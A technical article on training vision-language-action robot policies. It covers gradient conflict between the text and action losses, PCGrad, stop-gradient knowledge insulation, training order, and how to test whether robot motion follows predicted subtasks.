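A cosine of 1 means the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Any negative value is gradient conflict. The formula divides by the length of each gradient, so the cosine does not indicate which loss has the larger gradient.

To see when a conflict does harm, follow a small step of size $\eta$ down the combined gradient $g_t+\alpha g_a$. The text loss changes by approximately

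$$\Delta L_{\text{text}} \approx -\eta\left(\|g_t\|^2+\alpha\,g_t\cdot g_a\right)$$

Suppose that the text gradient has length 1, the action gradient has length 0.3, and their cosine is −0.2. The dot product is $1\times0.3\times(-0.2)=-0.06$. At $\alpha=10$, the bracket equals $1-0.6=0.4$, so the text loss still falls, but only 40 percent as fast as it would without the action loss. It starts to rise when $\alpha$ exceeds

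$$\alpha^*=\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|g_a\|\,|\cos(g_t,g_a)|}=\frac{1}{0.3\times0.2}\approx16.7$$

The same calculation for the action loss gives a lower limit, because a very small $\alpha$ lets the text gradient push the action loss up:

| $\alpha$ | Change in text loss, per unit of $\eta$ | Change in action loss, per unit of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | +0.015 |
| 1 | −0.94 | −0.03 |
| 10 | −0.40 | −0.84 |
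| 20 | +0.20 | −1.74 |

Both losses fall for any $\alpha$ between about 0.67 and 16.7, despite the conflict. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, and Adam's rescaling would shift the limits. It also covers only the shared weights. The action expert can still reduce the action loss even when the backbone's update would increase it.

### How PCGrad changes the update

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is a method that removes the opposing part of each gradient before the optimiser uses it. With two losses, it works as follows:

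1. Compute the gradient of each weighted loss separately on the shared weights.
2. Take the dot product of the two gradients. If it is zero or positive, add them as usual.
3. If it is negative, subtract from the text gradient the part that points against the action gradient: $g_t' = g_t - \dfrac{g_t\cdot g_a}{\|g_a\|^2}\,g_a$.
4. Do the same for the action gradient, using the original text gradient: $g_a' = g_a - \dfrac{g_a\cdot g_t}{\|g_t\|^2}\,g_t$.
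5. Add $g_t'$ and $g_a'$, and pass the sum to the optimiser.

In two dimensions, the gradients from the example could be $(1,\,0)$ for text and, after multiplying by $\alpha=10$, $(-0.6,\,2.94)$ for actions. Their ordinary sum is $(0.4,\,2.94)$. PCGrad changes the text gradient to $(0.96,\,0.20)$ and the action gradient to $(0,\,2.94)$, which add up to $(0.96,\,3.14)$. With PCGrad, the text loss falls at a rate of 0.96 instead of 0.40, and the action loss at 0.86 instead of 0.84.

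For two losses and a small enough step of plain gradient descent, PCGrad never increases either loss, whatever the value of $\alpha$. But it doesn't balance the sizes of the two gradients, so the sum in the example still points mostly in the direction of the action gradient. PCGrad also needs a separate backward pass for each loss and enough memory to hold both gradients, which takes substantial compute and memory for a backbone with billions of weights.

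### Four measurements of agreement and conflict

Four projects from 2026 measured how the gradients of two losses relate in a VLA, with results that range from clear agreement to almost complete opposition. They compared different losses:

| System | Losses compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenPB | Action tokens and flow matching | Cosine | +0.19 to +0.31 |
| 3DThinkVLA | Answers about images and actions | Subspace similarity | About 0.4 |
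| ATI-VLA | Future observations and actions | Cosine on shared weights | −0.29 |
| Concertina | Relative and absolute actions | Cosine on hidden states | −0.891 |

None of them compares the loss on subtask text with the loss on the actions that follow it.

TokenPB's positive cosines are unsurprising, because both of its losses train the model to predict the same movement, encoded in different ways. Any feature that helps the backbone predict action tokens should also help the expert. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the token loss made the flow-matching loss fall faster. This is mild evidence that the two action losses in a policy like π0.5 can share a backbone without interfering with each other.

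#### 3DThinkVLA and a measure without a sign

3DThinkVLA comes closest to the comparison of interest, since one of its losses is next-token prediction on text. The text consists of answers about photographs, however, and half of the examples include written reasoning about distances and directions. Shi and colleagues took the gradients of the text loss and the action loss on one weight matrix in the backbone's last attention layer. They treated each gradient matrix as a subspace, meaning the set of directions that its columns span, and calculated how much the two subspaces overlap:

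$$\text{PSS}=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(P_{\text{text}}P_{\text{act}})}{\min(r_{\text{text}},\,r_{\text{act}})}$$

Each $P$ is the matrix that projects onto one subspace, and each $r$ is the number of independent directions in that subspace. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it stayed at about 0.4 during training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the tasks reinforce each other and that their gradients do not conflict.

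The measure cannot support that conclusion because it ignores the sign of the gradients. A gradient matrix and its negative span the same subspace, so two losses whose gradients point in exactly opposite directions would score 1. A score of 0.4 could also arise by chance, since it is the expected score for random subspaces when the larger one fills 40 percent of the available dimensions. The paper does not give the ranks of the two gradient matrices, which would show whether this is the case.

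The success rates are better evidence. On LIBERO, adding the spatial questions to the training data raised average success from 95.8 to 97.9 percent, so the text loss evidently did no serious harm to the actions. Adding ordinary questions about images in place of the spatial ones raised it to 97.4 percent.

#### ATI-VLA and the effect of PCGrad

In *ATI-VLA*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict future observations as well as actions, using the sum of the two losses. They measured an average cosine of −0.29 between the gradients of the two losses on the shared weights. DreamVLA, an earlier model that also predicts the future, had an average of −0.23.

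Only 39 percent of the gradient pairs in their own model had a negative cosine. For the average across all pairs to reach −0.29, those pairs must have averaged −0.74 or lower. Most updates therefore had no conflict, but a minority had severe conflict. The average alone does not show this pattern, so the share of negative pairs is worth recording too.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the same model with PCGrad. The average cosine rose to −0.09 and the share of negative pairs fell to 21 percent. These figures presumably describe the gradients before projection, because PCGrad's projection turns a cosine of −0.2 into +0.2. If so, training with PCGrad led the model to weights where the two losses conflicted less.

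| Model | RoboTwin success (%) | Real-robot success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with no prediction of the future | 58.8 | 55 |
| Future prediction, ordinary sum of losses | 52.4 | 48 |
| Future prediction with PCGrad | 57.6 | 55 |
| ATI-VLA | 72.3 | 70 |

PCGrad raised success by 5.2 points in simulation and 7 points on real robots. With 400 simulated trials and 125 real ones per model, those gains are about 1.5 and 1.1 standard errors, so they are encouraging but not conclusive. PCGrad only brought the model back to the level of OpenVLA-OFT, which ATI-VLA builds on, so removing the conflict did not make the extra prediction task useful.

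ATI-VLA avoids the conflict by training in two stages. It first learns a shared code for observations and actions, then freezes that part and trains the policy on the action loss alone. Its much higher scores cannot be attributed entirely to avoiding the conflict, since it also feeds the learned code into the backbone through added layers.

#### Concertina's two descriptions of one movement

The −0.891 from Concertina is by far the strongest conflict, and it comes from an experiment designed to provoke conflict. Wang and colleagues started with an 8.35-billion-parameter shared-backbone model that predicts relative actions, which describe movement from the robot's current position. They then added a second decoder, with frozen weights, that read absolute actions, or target positions, from the same hidden states. Training could reduce the second decoder's loss only by changing those hidden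 states, and the changes interfered with the first decoder.

The measurement used eight fixed windows of CALVIN data and took gradients with respect to the backbone's hidden states (its internal features), not its weights. The gradients of the two losses opposed each other at 99 percent of the action positions. Although the second loss had a weight of only 0.5, its weighted gradient was 0.88 times as long as the main loss's gradient. The model trained with both losses completed an average of 0.24 out of five tasks, compared with 2.97 for the version trained on relative actions only.

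A small step along the combined gradient should still have lowered the main loss, at about a fifth of the normal rate ($1-0.881\times0.891\approx0.215$). But at the end of training, the main loss was five times as high as when training on a single objective. A conflict can evidently do much more harm over thousands of steps than you would predict from a measurement at one moment.

The damage also varied with depth. Wang and colleagues compared how the weights of the two versions had moved during training. The cosine between the directions of change fell from 0.60 at layer 2 to 0.14 at layer 22. A single cosine for the whole backbone can therefore miss a conflict in its later layers.

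The −0.891 figure is not a sound estimate for subtask text and actions. The two have separate outputs, so one hidden state does not have to fit two incompatible coordinate systems through a frozen decoder.

### Why a negative cosine need not mean worse behaviour

Negative cosines are a normal result of successful training on two losses. At a minimum of the combined loss, the total gradient on the shared weights is zero:

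$$g_t+\alpha\,g_a=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_t=-\alpha\,g_a$$

When the network has found the best compromise for a given $\alpha$, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, unless both are zero, so their cosine is −1. Any further improvement on one loss would be outweighed by a worsening of the other. Real training stops before this point and its gradients are noisy, so the measured cosine is usually much less extreme. But a cosine that drifts downwards late in training may only mean that the model is close to this compromise. The lengths of the gradients help to distinguish this from a harmful conflict. A strong conflict between two tiny gradients changes very little, whereas a moderate one between large gradients early in training could hold back learning.

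A rise in the training loss can also be harmless. An action loss that keeps the backbone from memorising subtask labels might raise the text loss in training but improve subtask predictions in a new kitchen. Only tests on unseen recordings or in unseen rooms would show this.

In the TokenPB sweep, a higher gradient cosine did not always come with higher success. The cosine was highest, at +0.31, with $\beta=1$, but success was higher at $\beta=3$ and $\beta=5$.

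Gradient cosine measures whether two losses can share weights, not whether the motion follows the text, so agreement between the gradients doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A backbone that learns to recognise plates lowers both the text loss and the action loss, so the cosine may well be positive, but the action expert could still use the picture and ignore the word "plate". 3DThinkVLA describes a related problem, in which a model that had learned to reason about space from questions tended not to use that ability when its prompt asked for actions.

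### Measuring subtask text against actions

A developer with a coupled policy can make the missing comparison with a few extra backward passes per checkpoint:

1. Fix a set of several hundred labelled frames, along with the noise and mixing times for flow matching.
2. Compute the gradient of the subtask words alone on the backbone, leaving out action tokens and web text.
3. Compute the gradients of the action tokens alone and of the flow-matching error alone on the same weights.
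4. Record the length of each gradient and the cosine of each pair, layer by layer, at several points in training.

In an insulated policy, the flow-matching gradient on the backbone is zero, so only the comparison between subtask words and action tokens remains.

Noise pulls these cosines towards zero, and it helps to know by how much. The developer can split the frames at random into two halves and compare each loss with itself. Suppose that the text gradients from the two halves have a cosine of 0.25, the action gradients have one of 0.16, and the text gradient from one half has a cosine of −0.1 with the action gradient from the other. If the noise in the halves is independent, the underlying cosine is roughly

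$$\frac{-0.1}{\sqrt{0.25\times0.16}}=-0.5$$

A measured value that looks negligible would then reflect a substantial conflict. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the halves should come from different recordings.

The gradient lengths also give a sensible starting point for $\alpha$. In the worked example, $\alpha=1/0.3\approx3.3$ makes the weighted action gradient the same length as the text gradient. The text loss then falls at 80 percent of its full rate, compared with 40 percent at $\alpha=10$. Short runs with $\alpha$ at about 1, 3, 10 and 30 would then cover a wide range without much compute. The developer should compare these runs on the accuracy of predicted subtasks in unseen recordings and on success at the task, because the combined loss depends on $\alpha$ and so is not comparable between runs.

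## Deciding whether the action loss should update the language model

In coupled training, the action expert's flow-matching loss updates both the expert and the backbone, and a loss weight sets how strongly it changes the backbone. Insulated training uses a stop-gradient so that this loss updates only the expert, while the backbone learns from text and action tokens.

The usual argument for insulation is that a new expert has random weights, while the backbone already holds features learned from a lot of web data. A toy network with two weights shows how training them together can go wrong. The backbone multiplies an input of 2 by its weight $w=0.5$, which gives 1, and the expert multiplies the result by its weight $u$. The correct output is 1. If $u$ starts at 0.3, the squared error has a gradient of −0.84 on $w$, so training raises $w$. If $u$ starts at −0.3, the gradient is +1.56 and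 training lowers $w$. The data are identical in both cases, so the direction of the backbone's update depends only on the expert's random starting value.

Driess and colleagues suspect that updates like these are why π0 often ignores instructions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, add that the expert learns from recordings in which the task can often be inferred from the picture alone. If the expert relies on the picture, it can train the backbone to neglect the instruction.

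But insulation also keeps useful information from the language model. The expert's loss indicates which features precise movement requires, such as the exact angle of a handle, which captions rarely mention. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, also question how much protection insulation adds. Fine-tuning the whole backbone on a narrow set of robot recordings can damage its language ability regardless of which losses update it, and many developers already mix in vision-language data to prevent that.

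### What the stop-gradient blocks

The expert and the backbone interact only through attention. At each layer, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its features. It compares its query with the keys of other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Let $b$ stand for backbone positions, which hold the images and words, and $a$ for expert positions, which hold the noisy action chunk. The output at the expert positions is

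$$E_a = P_{ab}V_b + P_{aa}V_a, \qquad \big(P_{ab}\;\;P_{aa}\big)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(Q_aK_b^\top\;\;\;Q_aK_a^\top\big)$$

where $P_{ab}$ contains the weights that expert positions give to backbone positions. Backbone positions attend only to each other, so their output is $E_b=P_{bb}V_b$.

The flow-matching loss can therefore reach the backbone's weights $\theta_b$ only through the keys and values that the expert reads:

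$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{flow}}}{\partial\theta_b}=\sum_{\text{layers}}\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{flow}}}{\partial K_b}\frac{\partial K_b}{\partial\theta_b}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{flow}}}{\partial V_b}\frac{\partial V_b}{\partial\theta_b}\right)$$

The derivatives with respect to $K_b$ and $V_b$ count only the expert's direct use of them at that layer. Driess and colleagues give the expert protected copies of both:

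$$E_a = P_{ab}\operatorname{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a, \qquad \big(P_{ab}\;\;P_{aa}\big)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(Q_a\operatorname{sg}(K_b)^\top\;\;\;Q_aK_a^\top\big)$$

The stop-gradient operator $\operatorname{sg}$ returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, so a network with given weights produces the same actions with or without it. In the backward pass its derivative is zero, which removes both terms from the sum. If it were applied only to the keys, gradients from the action loss would still reach the backbone through the values. The operator is not applied to the expert's own queries $Q_a$, so the expert can still learn which parts of the image to attend to. Nor is it applied to the backbone's attention to itself, so the text and action-token losses train the backbone as usual.

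With the stop-gradient in place, the gradient of the total loss $L_{\text{text}}+\alpha L_{\text{flow}}$ splits cleanly between the two sets of weights:

$$\nabla_{\theta_b}L=\nabla_{\theta_b}L_{\text{text}}, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_a}L=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_a}L_{\text{flow}}$$

Now $\alpha$ only rescales the expert's gradient, which has little effect under Adam, so Driess and colleagues set $\alpha=1$. However, many training programs clip gradients, which means shrinking them all when their combined length exceeds a limit. If a program clips the expert and backbone together, a large $\alpha$ will also shrink the backbone's updates.

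A simple way to test the implementation is to run a backward pass on the flow-matching loss alone and check that every gradient on the backbone is exactly zero.

### Knowledge insulation and its baselines

Driess and colleagues introduced the method in May 2025 as part of a recipe that they call knowledge insulation. The recipe also trains the backbone on FAST action tokens and mixes in vision-language data. Their main comparisons change these parts in different combinations:

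| Policy | Action tokens | Flow matching | Stop-gradient | Vision-language data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full recipe without vision-language data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coupled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coupled without vision-language data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| π0 | No | Yes | No | No |
| π0 with FAST | Yes | No | – | No |

They also retrained three other designs on their data, including HybridVLA, which lets action tokens attend to the flow-matching inputs. The tests included putting three items in a kitchen drawer in an unfamiliar room, folding a shirt, and clearing 12 objects from a table into separate containers for dishes and rubbish. They ran each policy for ten episodes per task.

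The drawer task gave the clearest result for insulation. The full recipe scored significantly higher than every baseline, and both coupled training and π0 had trouble following instructions. However, the coupled policy in the instruction-following comparison apparently had no vision-language data, so that comparison shows what insulation adds when nothing else helps preserve the backbone's language ability.

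Results for clearing the table were more mixed. Coupled training also performed well when the policy was trained on a single type of robot. When trained on many types, the coupled policy completed less of the task than the full recipe, but it still followed instructions well if the mix included vision-language data. Removing those data lowered instruction following most in the coupled policy. Vision-language data were also particularly important when the robot had to pick up kinds of object it had never seen in training. Driess and colleagues conclude that a stop-gradient, vision-language data or both can improve instruction following.

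Their best-known result is that π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar score on the table task. Training on both encodings of the actions adds about 20 percent to the computation for each step, so the new recipe needs about $1.2/7.5=16$ percent of π0's total computation. The action tokens probably account for most of this speed-up. Choghari and colleagues attribute it to insulation, but π0 also lacked action tokens, and the version of π0 trained only on FAST tokens learned just as quickly as the new recipe.

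Freezing the backbone is a simpler way to protect it, but this failed, with performance as low as 0 percent. A pretrained VLM has learned nothing about motor control, and an expert with 300 million weights could not make up for that. Driess and colleagues therefore say the stop-gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions in its own output.

Anyone using π0.5 as an example of insulation may want to check which version they have. Several later papers list it as insulated, but Driess and colleagues describe its second stage as joint training, a term they also use for the policy without a stop-gradient. The public π0.5 code in the LeRobot library had no stop-gradient when Choghari and colleagues extended it, so fine-tuning with that code would have let the action loss update the language model by default.

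### Separating action tokens from gradients

All the main versions of knowledge insulation include action tokens, so its experiments don't show what a stop-gradient does without them. Hancock and colleagues, from NVIDIA, Princeton and Stanford, varied the stop-gradient and the action tokens separately. Most of their experiments used a driving policy with a two-billion-parameter VLM and an equally wide flow-matching expert. The VLM writes a short rationale, naming the relevant road users and the intended response, and the expert then predicts 6.4 seconds of acceleration and steering.

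They trained the policy with and without a loss on action tokens, and with and without a stop-gradient. Every version also learned from questions about images and from written rationales. When they turned off the action-token loss, they kept the same denominator in the average, so the remaining text kept its weight. They repeated these four conditions with three training orders:

- **Together.** The VLM and expert trained jointly for 300,000 steps.
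- **Backbone first.** The VLM trained alone for 100,000 steps, and then both trained for 200,000.
- **Expert first.** The expert trained against a frozen VLM for 100,000 steps, and then both trained for 200,000.

#### Prediction error and simulated driving

In the open-loop test, the policy predicted a path from recorded images, and the error was the average distance between that path and the one the car actually took. With the components trained together and no action tokens, coupling cut this error by 26 percent on 1,434 ordinary scenes and by 24 percent on 273 unusual ones. With action tokens, there was little difference between coupling and insulation, though insulation was slightly better on the ordinary scenes. The other two training orders gave the same general pattern.

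This suggests that action tokens and the expert's gradient partly substitute for each other. Without either, the backbone isn't trained to predict future movement, so the expert has to use features learned for answering questions and writing rationales.

In the closed-loop test, the policy drove a simulated car, so its mistakes affected what it saw next. It drove through each of 827 scenes five times. The table gives the average share of the route completed, followed by the share of drives in which the car left the road or caused a collision.

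| Training order | Insulated, tokens | Coupled, tokens | Insulated, no tokens | Coupled, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.600 / 24.8% | 0.703 / 22.6% | 0.425 / 49.1% | 0.601 / 31.1% |
| Backbone first | 0.648 / 20.3% | 0.646 / 28.2% | 0.555 / 35.5% | 0.587 / 30.5% |
| Expert first | 0.597 / 22.0% | 0.625 / 23.1% | 0.538 / 42.9% | 0.604 / 32.1% |

When the components trained together, coupling raised route progress by 17 percent with action tokens and by about 40 percent without them. The 17 percent gain is surprising given how little coupling changed the open-loop error. Hancock and colleagues do not identify the cause. Perhaps the expert's gradient trains the backbone to keep details that matter only after the car has drifted from the recorded path.

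Policies made better route progress when the action loss updated the language model from the start. But the lowest rate of crashes and road departures came from a policy whose language model was first trained on action tokens and then insulated from the action loss. Letting the action loss update that model instead raised the rate from 20.3 to 28.2 percent without changing route progress.

The number of updates each component received also varied with the training order. The expert received about 197,000 updates when it trained first, 145,500 when both trained together and 97,000 when the backbone trained first. Differences between rows may therefore not be due to order alone, so comparisons within a row are fairer. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours, which limited the team to one run per condition, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

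#### Robot arms

Hancock and colleagues then tested two robot policies, again with both components trained from the start. One was their own reimplementation of π0.5, and the other was MolmoAct2, an open VLA from the research institute Ai2 (*MolmoAct2*, 2026). Each version attempted three simulated tasks 50 times each: stacking blocks on a tray, putting food in a bowl, and placing a sponge on a frying pan.

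| Training | π0.5 reimplementation, progress (%) | MolmoAct2, progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulated, action tokens | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Coupled, action tokens | 30.7 | 24.3 |
| Insulated, no action tokens | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Coupled, no action tokens | 32.9 | 36.5 |

Coupling helped both policies most when they had no action tokens. When MolmoAct2 had tokens, the gain from coupling was 2.3 points, which is small enough to be chance. Adding tokens to the coupled MolmoAct2 lowered progress by 12 points, so a second action signal does not always help.

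These scores give partial credit. On the pan task, bringing the gripper within 20 centimetres of the sponge earns a third of the points, so a score of 10 or 20 percent may come mostly from reaching. The scores were also low for a policy of this kind, as the released MolmoAct2 scored 32.9 percent after the same final adaptation.

Hancock and colleagues explain that MolmoAct2's developers trained the released model's backbone on action tokens before it had an expert. The developers also changed the gradient routing when they moved from broad training to fine-tuning for a particular robot, so the choice can change during training.

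Each simulated task used one fixed instruction, so a policy that ignored the words could in principle score just as well. The tests measure how well the backbone's features support movement, but they cannot detect the damage that insulation is supposed to prevent.

#### The written rationales

The driving rationales are closer to a predicted subtask, because the network generates them before the expert acts. Hancock and colleagues used a separate classifier to compare each rationale with a reference. When both components were trained together on action tokens, 64.7 percent of the insulated policy's rationales passed on ordinary scenes, compared with 64.9 percent of the coupled policy's. Without action tokens, the figures were 56.6 percent for the insulated policy and 63.5 percent for the coupled one, so coupling seems to have improved the rationales as well as the driving.

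That gain did not recur with the other training orders. Without tokens, insulation led by 1.7 points when the backbone trained first and by 0.8 when the expert trained first. On unusual scenes, insulation led in four of the six comparisons, by up to 7 points, but each pass rate there has a margin of error of about 6 points. Insulation therefore did not consistently improve the text. The classifier compared rationales with references, not with the car's path, so it could not detect when the car sped up after the network wrote that it should slow down.

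### Results from real robots

The strongest evidence for coupling on physical robots comes from the company X Square Robot. Its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy with a three-billion-parameter backbone, a separate action expert, and losses on action tokens, vision-language data and flow matching. The team trained four versions for 70,000 steps, each from a pretrained VLM, and tested them on five tasks:

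| Training | Average task progress (%) |
|---|---|
| Coupled, with action tokens | 57.0 |
| Insulated at first, then coupled | 49.6 |
| Coupled, without action tokens | 36.6 |
| Insulated, with action tokens | 31.9 |

All four versions scored similarly on questions about images, with the insulated one slightly ahead. That version did worst on all the action tasks. Its flow-matching loss fell more slowly and ended higher, which suggests that the expert could not extract enough information from the backbone's features to predict actions well.

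The size of the gap is hard to explain. After early training, flow matching accounts for only about 5 percent of the change in the backbone, and its gradient points in broadly the same direction as the action-token gradient. Yet blocking the flow-matching gradient lowered performance by 25 points. The team suggests that even a small contribution matters if it persists, but the experiment does not test this.

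Wall-OSS-0.5 differs from knowledge insulation in other ways that could affect the result. It uses its own action tokens, which are trained to relate to the camera images. Replacing FAST with these tokens raised progress from 29.3 to 48.1 percent on four tasks, almost as large an effect as changing whether the action loss updates the language model. Wall-OSS-0.5 also gives both token losses a weight of 0.01, equivalent to $\alpha=100$, and measures the flow-matching error on the recovered actions instead of the predicted direction. A team that copies only its handling of the gradient may not get the same gain.

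The experiment most similar to π0.5 gives the opposite result. In the four FineART-VLA models, all of which also learned from FAST tokens, insulating the language model from the action loss raised average success by 3.3 points with subtask training and by 8.7 points without it. The smaller gain is well within the margin of error, and the larger one is about 1.8 standard errors.

The pattern fits what Driess and colleagues found with vision-language data. Insulation appears to help most when the backbone has little other text to learn from, and subtask labels may provide some of the same protection. The effect of insulation varied by task. With subtask training, it raised the success rate for sorting tools from 12 to 28 percent but lowered the rate for folding a towel from 44 to 32 percent.

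FineART-VLA started from the public π0.5 weights, so its action expert was already trained to produce actions. If the gain from insulation is real, random initial weights cannot fully explain it. Another possible reason is that the recordings push the backbone towards visual shortcuts, as Xu and colleagues propose.

### Which component to train first

If a random expert is the problem, a developer can train it before letting its gradients into the backbone. Xu and colleagues do this with APT, short for action expert pretraining. The method has two stages:

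1. Freeze the VLM, hide all the words, and train half of the expert's attention layers on half of the data. The expert learns which movements are plausible in a scene without learning to ignore an instruction.
2. Insert a new attention layer after each existing one, reveal the words, and train on all the data. The backbone can now train along with the expert.

At every layer, a learned gate controls how much of the VLM's features the expert receives. This lets the expert incorporate language gradually while keeping the movement skills it learned in the first stage.

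Xu and colleagues compared four versions on a simulated task in which the robot had to pick up a named object and put it in a named container:

| Version | Familiar objects (%) | New objects (%) | New containers (%) | New objects and surroundings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, one stage | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Insulated, one stage | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Insulated, two stages | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
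| Coupled, two stages | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

In these four tests, training the expert first mattered much more than the stop-gradient. It raised the average by 22 points for the coupled version and 23.5 for the insulated one, while the stop-gradient changed the average by 4 points or less.

The insulated versions had no text or action-token loss, so their backbones apparently stayed frozen, but one averaged 80.5 percent, far better than the frozen backbones that Driess and colleagues tested. APT's expert processes the visual and language features further in its own layers, which may explain why it works with a backbone that was never trained on actions.

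On a real robot, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with new objects, containers or surroundings, and π0.5 succeeded in 36. The two have different backbones and training data, so this comparison does not measure the effect of training the expert first. In another real-robot test, which is more relevant to a policy that acts on subtasks, APT and π0.5 did about equally well when a person gave instructions for two familiar jobs one at a time. When a single prompt contained both jobs, π0.5 nearly always failed. A policy that predicts one subtask at a time does not have to act on such combined prompts, provided it chooses the subtasks correctly.

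Hancock and colleagues borrowed the idea of training the expert first but found no similar benefit. With action tokens and coupling, training the expert first gave a route progress of 0.625, compared with 0.703 when everything trained together. They did not add APT's extra layers, and driving involves far fewer possible instructions than handling objects on a crowded table. APT's largest gains were on new objects and containers, which the driving test does not cover.

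Training the backbone first suits a team that wants to add an expert to a model that already predicts action tokens. In the driving experiment, this order gave the best progress of any insulated policy. The X Square team blocked the gradient at first and removed the block later, but this did 7.4 points worse than coupling from the start. Training everything together from the start is the simplest option and gave the most progress in both comparisons. APT's order is worth trying if the robot has to understand unfamiliar instructions.

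### When the harmful gradient comes from another head

Policies often have extra outputs besides text and actions, and their gradients can do damage too. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, added a small network that predicts where the gripper will next touch something. It reads the backbone's features and passes one of its own intermediate features to the action expert. They tested it on LIBERO with a two-billion-parameter backbone:

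| Policy | Average success (%) | Success on the Goal suite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added network | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| Added network, gradient reaches the backbone | 85.5 | 62.0 |
| Added network, gradient blocked, best version | 96.2 | 96.2 |

The damage was greatest on Goal, the suite that depends most on the instruction. This supports the worry that new networks can harm a backbone's use of language. But the stop-gradient blocks only the contact-prediction loss. The action loss updates the backbone in all three policies, and the policy without the added network still succeeded 90.6 percent of the time on Goal. The study therefore gives no reason to stop the action loss from updating the backbone.

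The 85.5 percent figure comes from a preliminary version of the setup, so it is not exactly comparable with the other two. The paper also reports that Goal success fell below 32 percent in early experiments, but does not explain why this differs from the 62 percent figure. All the main runs used one random seed. The practical lesson for someone building a subtask policy is to decide separately for each added output, such as an object detector or a progress estimator, whether to use a stop-gradient.

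### Choosing for a given policy

The right choice depends on what else trains the backbone and on when the expert joins it:

| Situation | Start with | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The backbone has no action-token loss | Coupled | Insulated driving error was about a third higher, and robot progress less than half |
| Action tokens plus plenty of subtask text or vision-language data, with everything trained together | Coupled | Higher progress in simulated driving, on robot arms and in Wall-OSS-0.5 |
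| Action tokens but little other text | Insulated | Better instruction following in the drawer test and higher success in FineART-VLA |
| A new expert joins a backbone that already predicts action tokens | Insulated | Equal driving progress, with fewer crashes and road departures |

A π0.5-style policy trained in one stage falls in the second row, where the evidence is not settled. FineART-VLA did slightly better with insulation even though it had subtask text, and the larger gains from coupling come from tests that measured task progress. The fourth row rests on one simulated driving experiment. In both cases, a team that can do a second run should train the other version with the same data and number of steps.

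Insulation spares a small team from tuning $\alpha$. Comparing it with a coupled run would be unfair if that run's $\alpha$ were poorly chosen.

The comparison should include scenes where several subtasks are possible, because otherwise the policy can choose the movement from the picture alone. It should also count crashes, drops and collisions separately from progress, since the driving results show that one can get worse while the other stays the same.

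#### Why a language benchmark cannot settle it

How well a policy's backbone still answers questions is easy to measure, but it can reveal little about how well the policy moves a robot, so it is a weak basis for choosing between versions. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 scored 8.2 percent on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, while the VLM it came from scored 53.8 percent. Yet π0.5 succeeded 90 percent of the time on LIBERO's Goal suite, where it needs the instruction to choose the task.

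They then restored most of the lost ability to answer questions about images without retraining either model. Their method subtracts the VLM's weights from π0.5's, breaks the difference at each layer into components, and learns how much of each component to keep. The merged model scored 48.7 percent on VQAv2, a gain of 40 points, while its average success on three LIBERO suites fell from 91.3 to 90.2 percent.

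In Wall-OSS-0.5, the version that insulated the language model from the action loss scored best on questions about images but produced the worst movements. The final coupled model lost 15 points on general questions about photographs but gained 21.8 points at locating objects that a robot has to handle, so whether coupling seems to help or harm the language model can depend on the benchmark.

The action expert may fail to use the subtask even if the backbone keeps its language ability. A stop-gradient can only help keep the subtask information available, so a developer has to test the robot's movements to find out whether the expert uses it.

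## Testing whether the motion carries out the predicted subtask

To measure plan adherence, a developer compares the subtasks a policy wrote with the movements that followed. Task success can't replace this comparison, because a robot can finish a job while ignoring its own text. The test has four steps:

1. Log every subtask with the time at which it took effect.
2. Before any trials, define what counts as attempting and as achieving each subtask.
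3. Have someone who doesn't know how the task ended judge what each movement did.
4. Report plan quality, adherence and task success as separate figures.

### Logging the text and defining the action

The log should record when the policy finished writing a subtask and when the robot began moving under the first action chunk based on it. The period to judge starts at the later time, because the robot may still be executing a chunk based on the old text when new text appears. With π0.5's chunks, this could last up to a second.

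Identical subtasks in a row should count as one. Otherwise, if the policy rewrites its text for every one-second chunk, a ten-second grasp would count as ten "pick up the plate" subtasks. Some subtasks are also replaced before the robot can act on them. The developer can exclude subtasks that last less than one chunk, but should report how many were excluded, since frequent brief subtasks are themselves a fault.

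Definitions for a kitchen robot might look like this:

| Subtask | Attempted | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| "pick up the plate" | The gripper goes to the plate and closes on it or beside it | The gripper holds the plate off the counter for one second |
| "put the plate in the sink" | The arm carries the plate towards the sink | The plate rests in the sink and the gripper has let go |
| "open the drawer" | The gripper reaches the handle and pulls | The drawer is open wide enough for the object |

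When Black and colleagues tested how well π0.5 follows instructions, they separately measured how often the robot selected the named object (the language-following rate) and how often it put that object in the right place (the success rate). *Do What You Say* (2025) uses only the stricter standard, under which actions are aligned with the text plan if they lead to outcomes that match it. By that definition, a robot that drops a plate has departed from the plan, even if the text correctly predicted what the robot would try to do.

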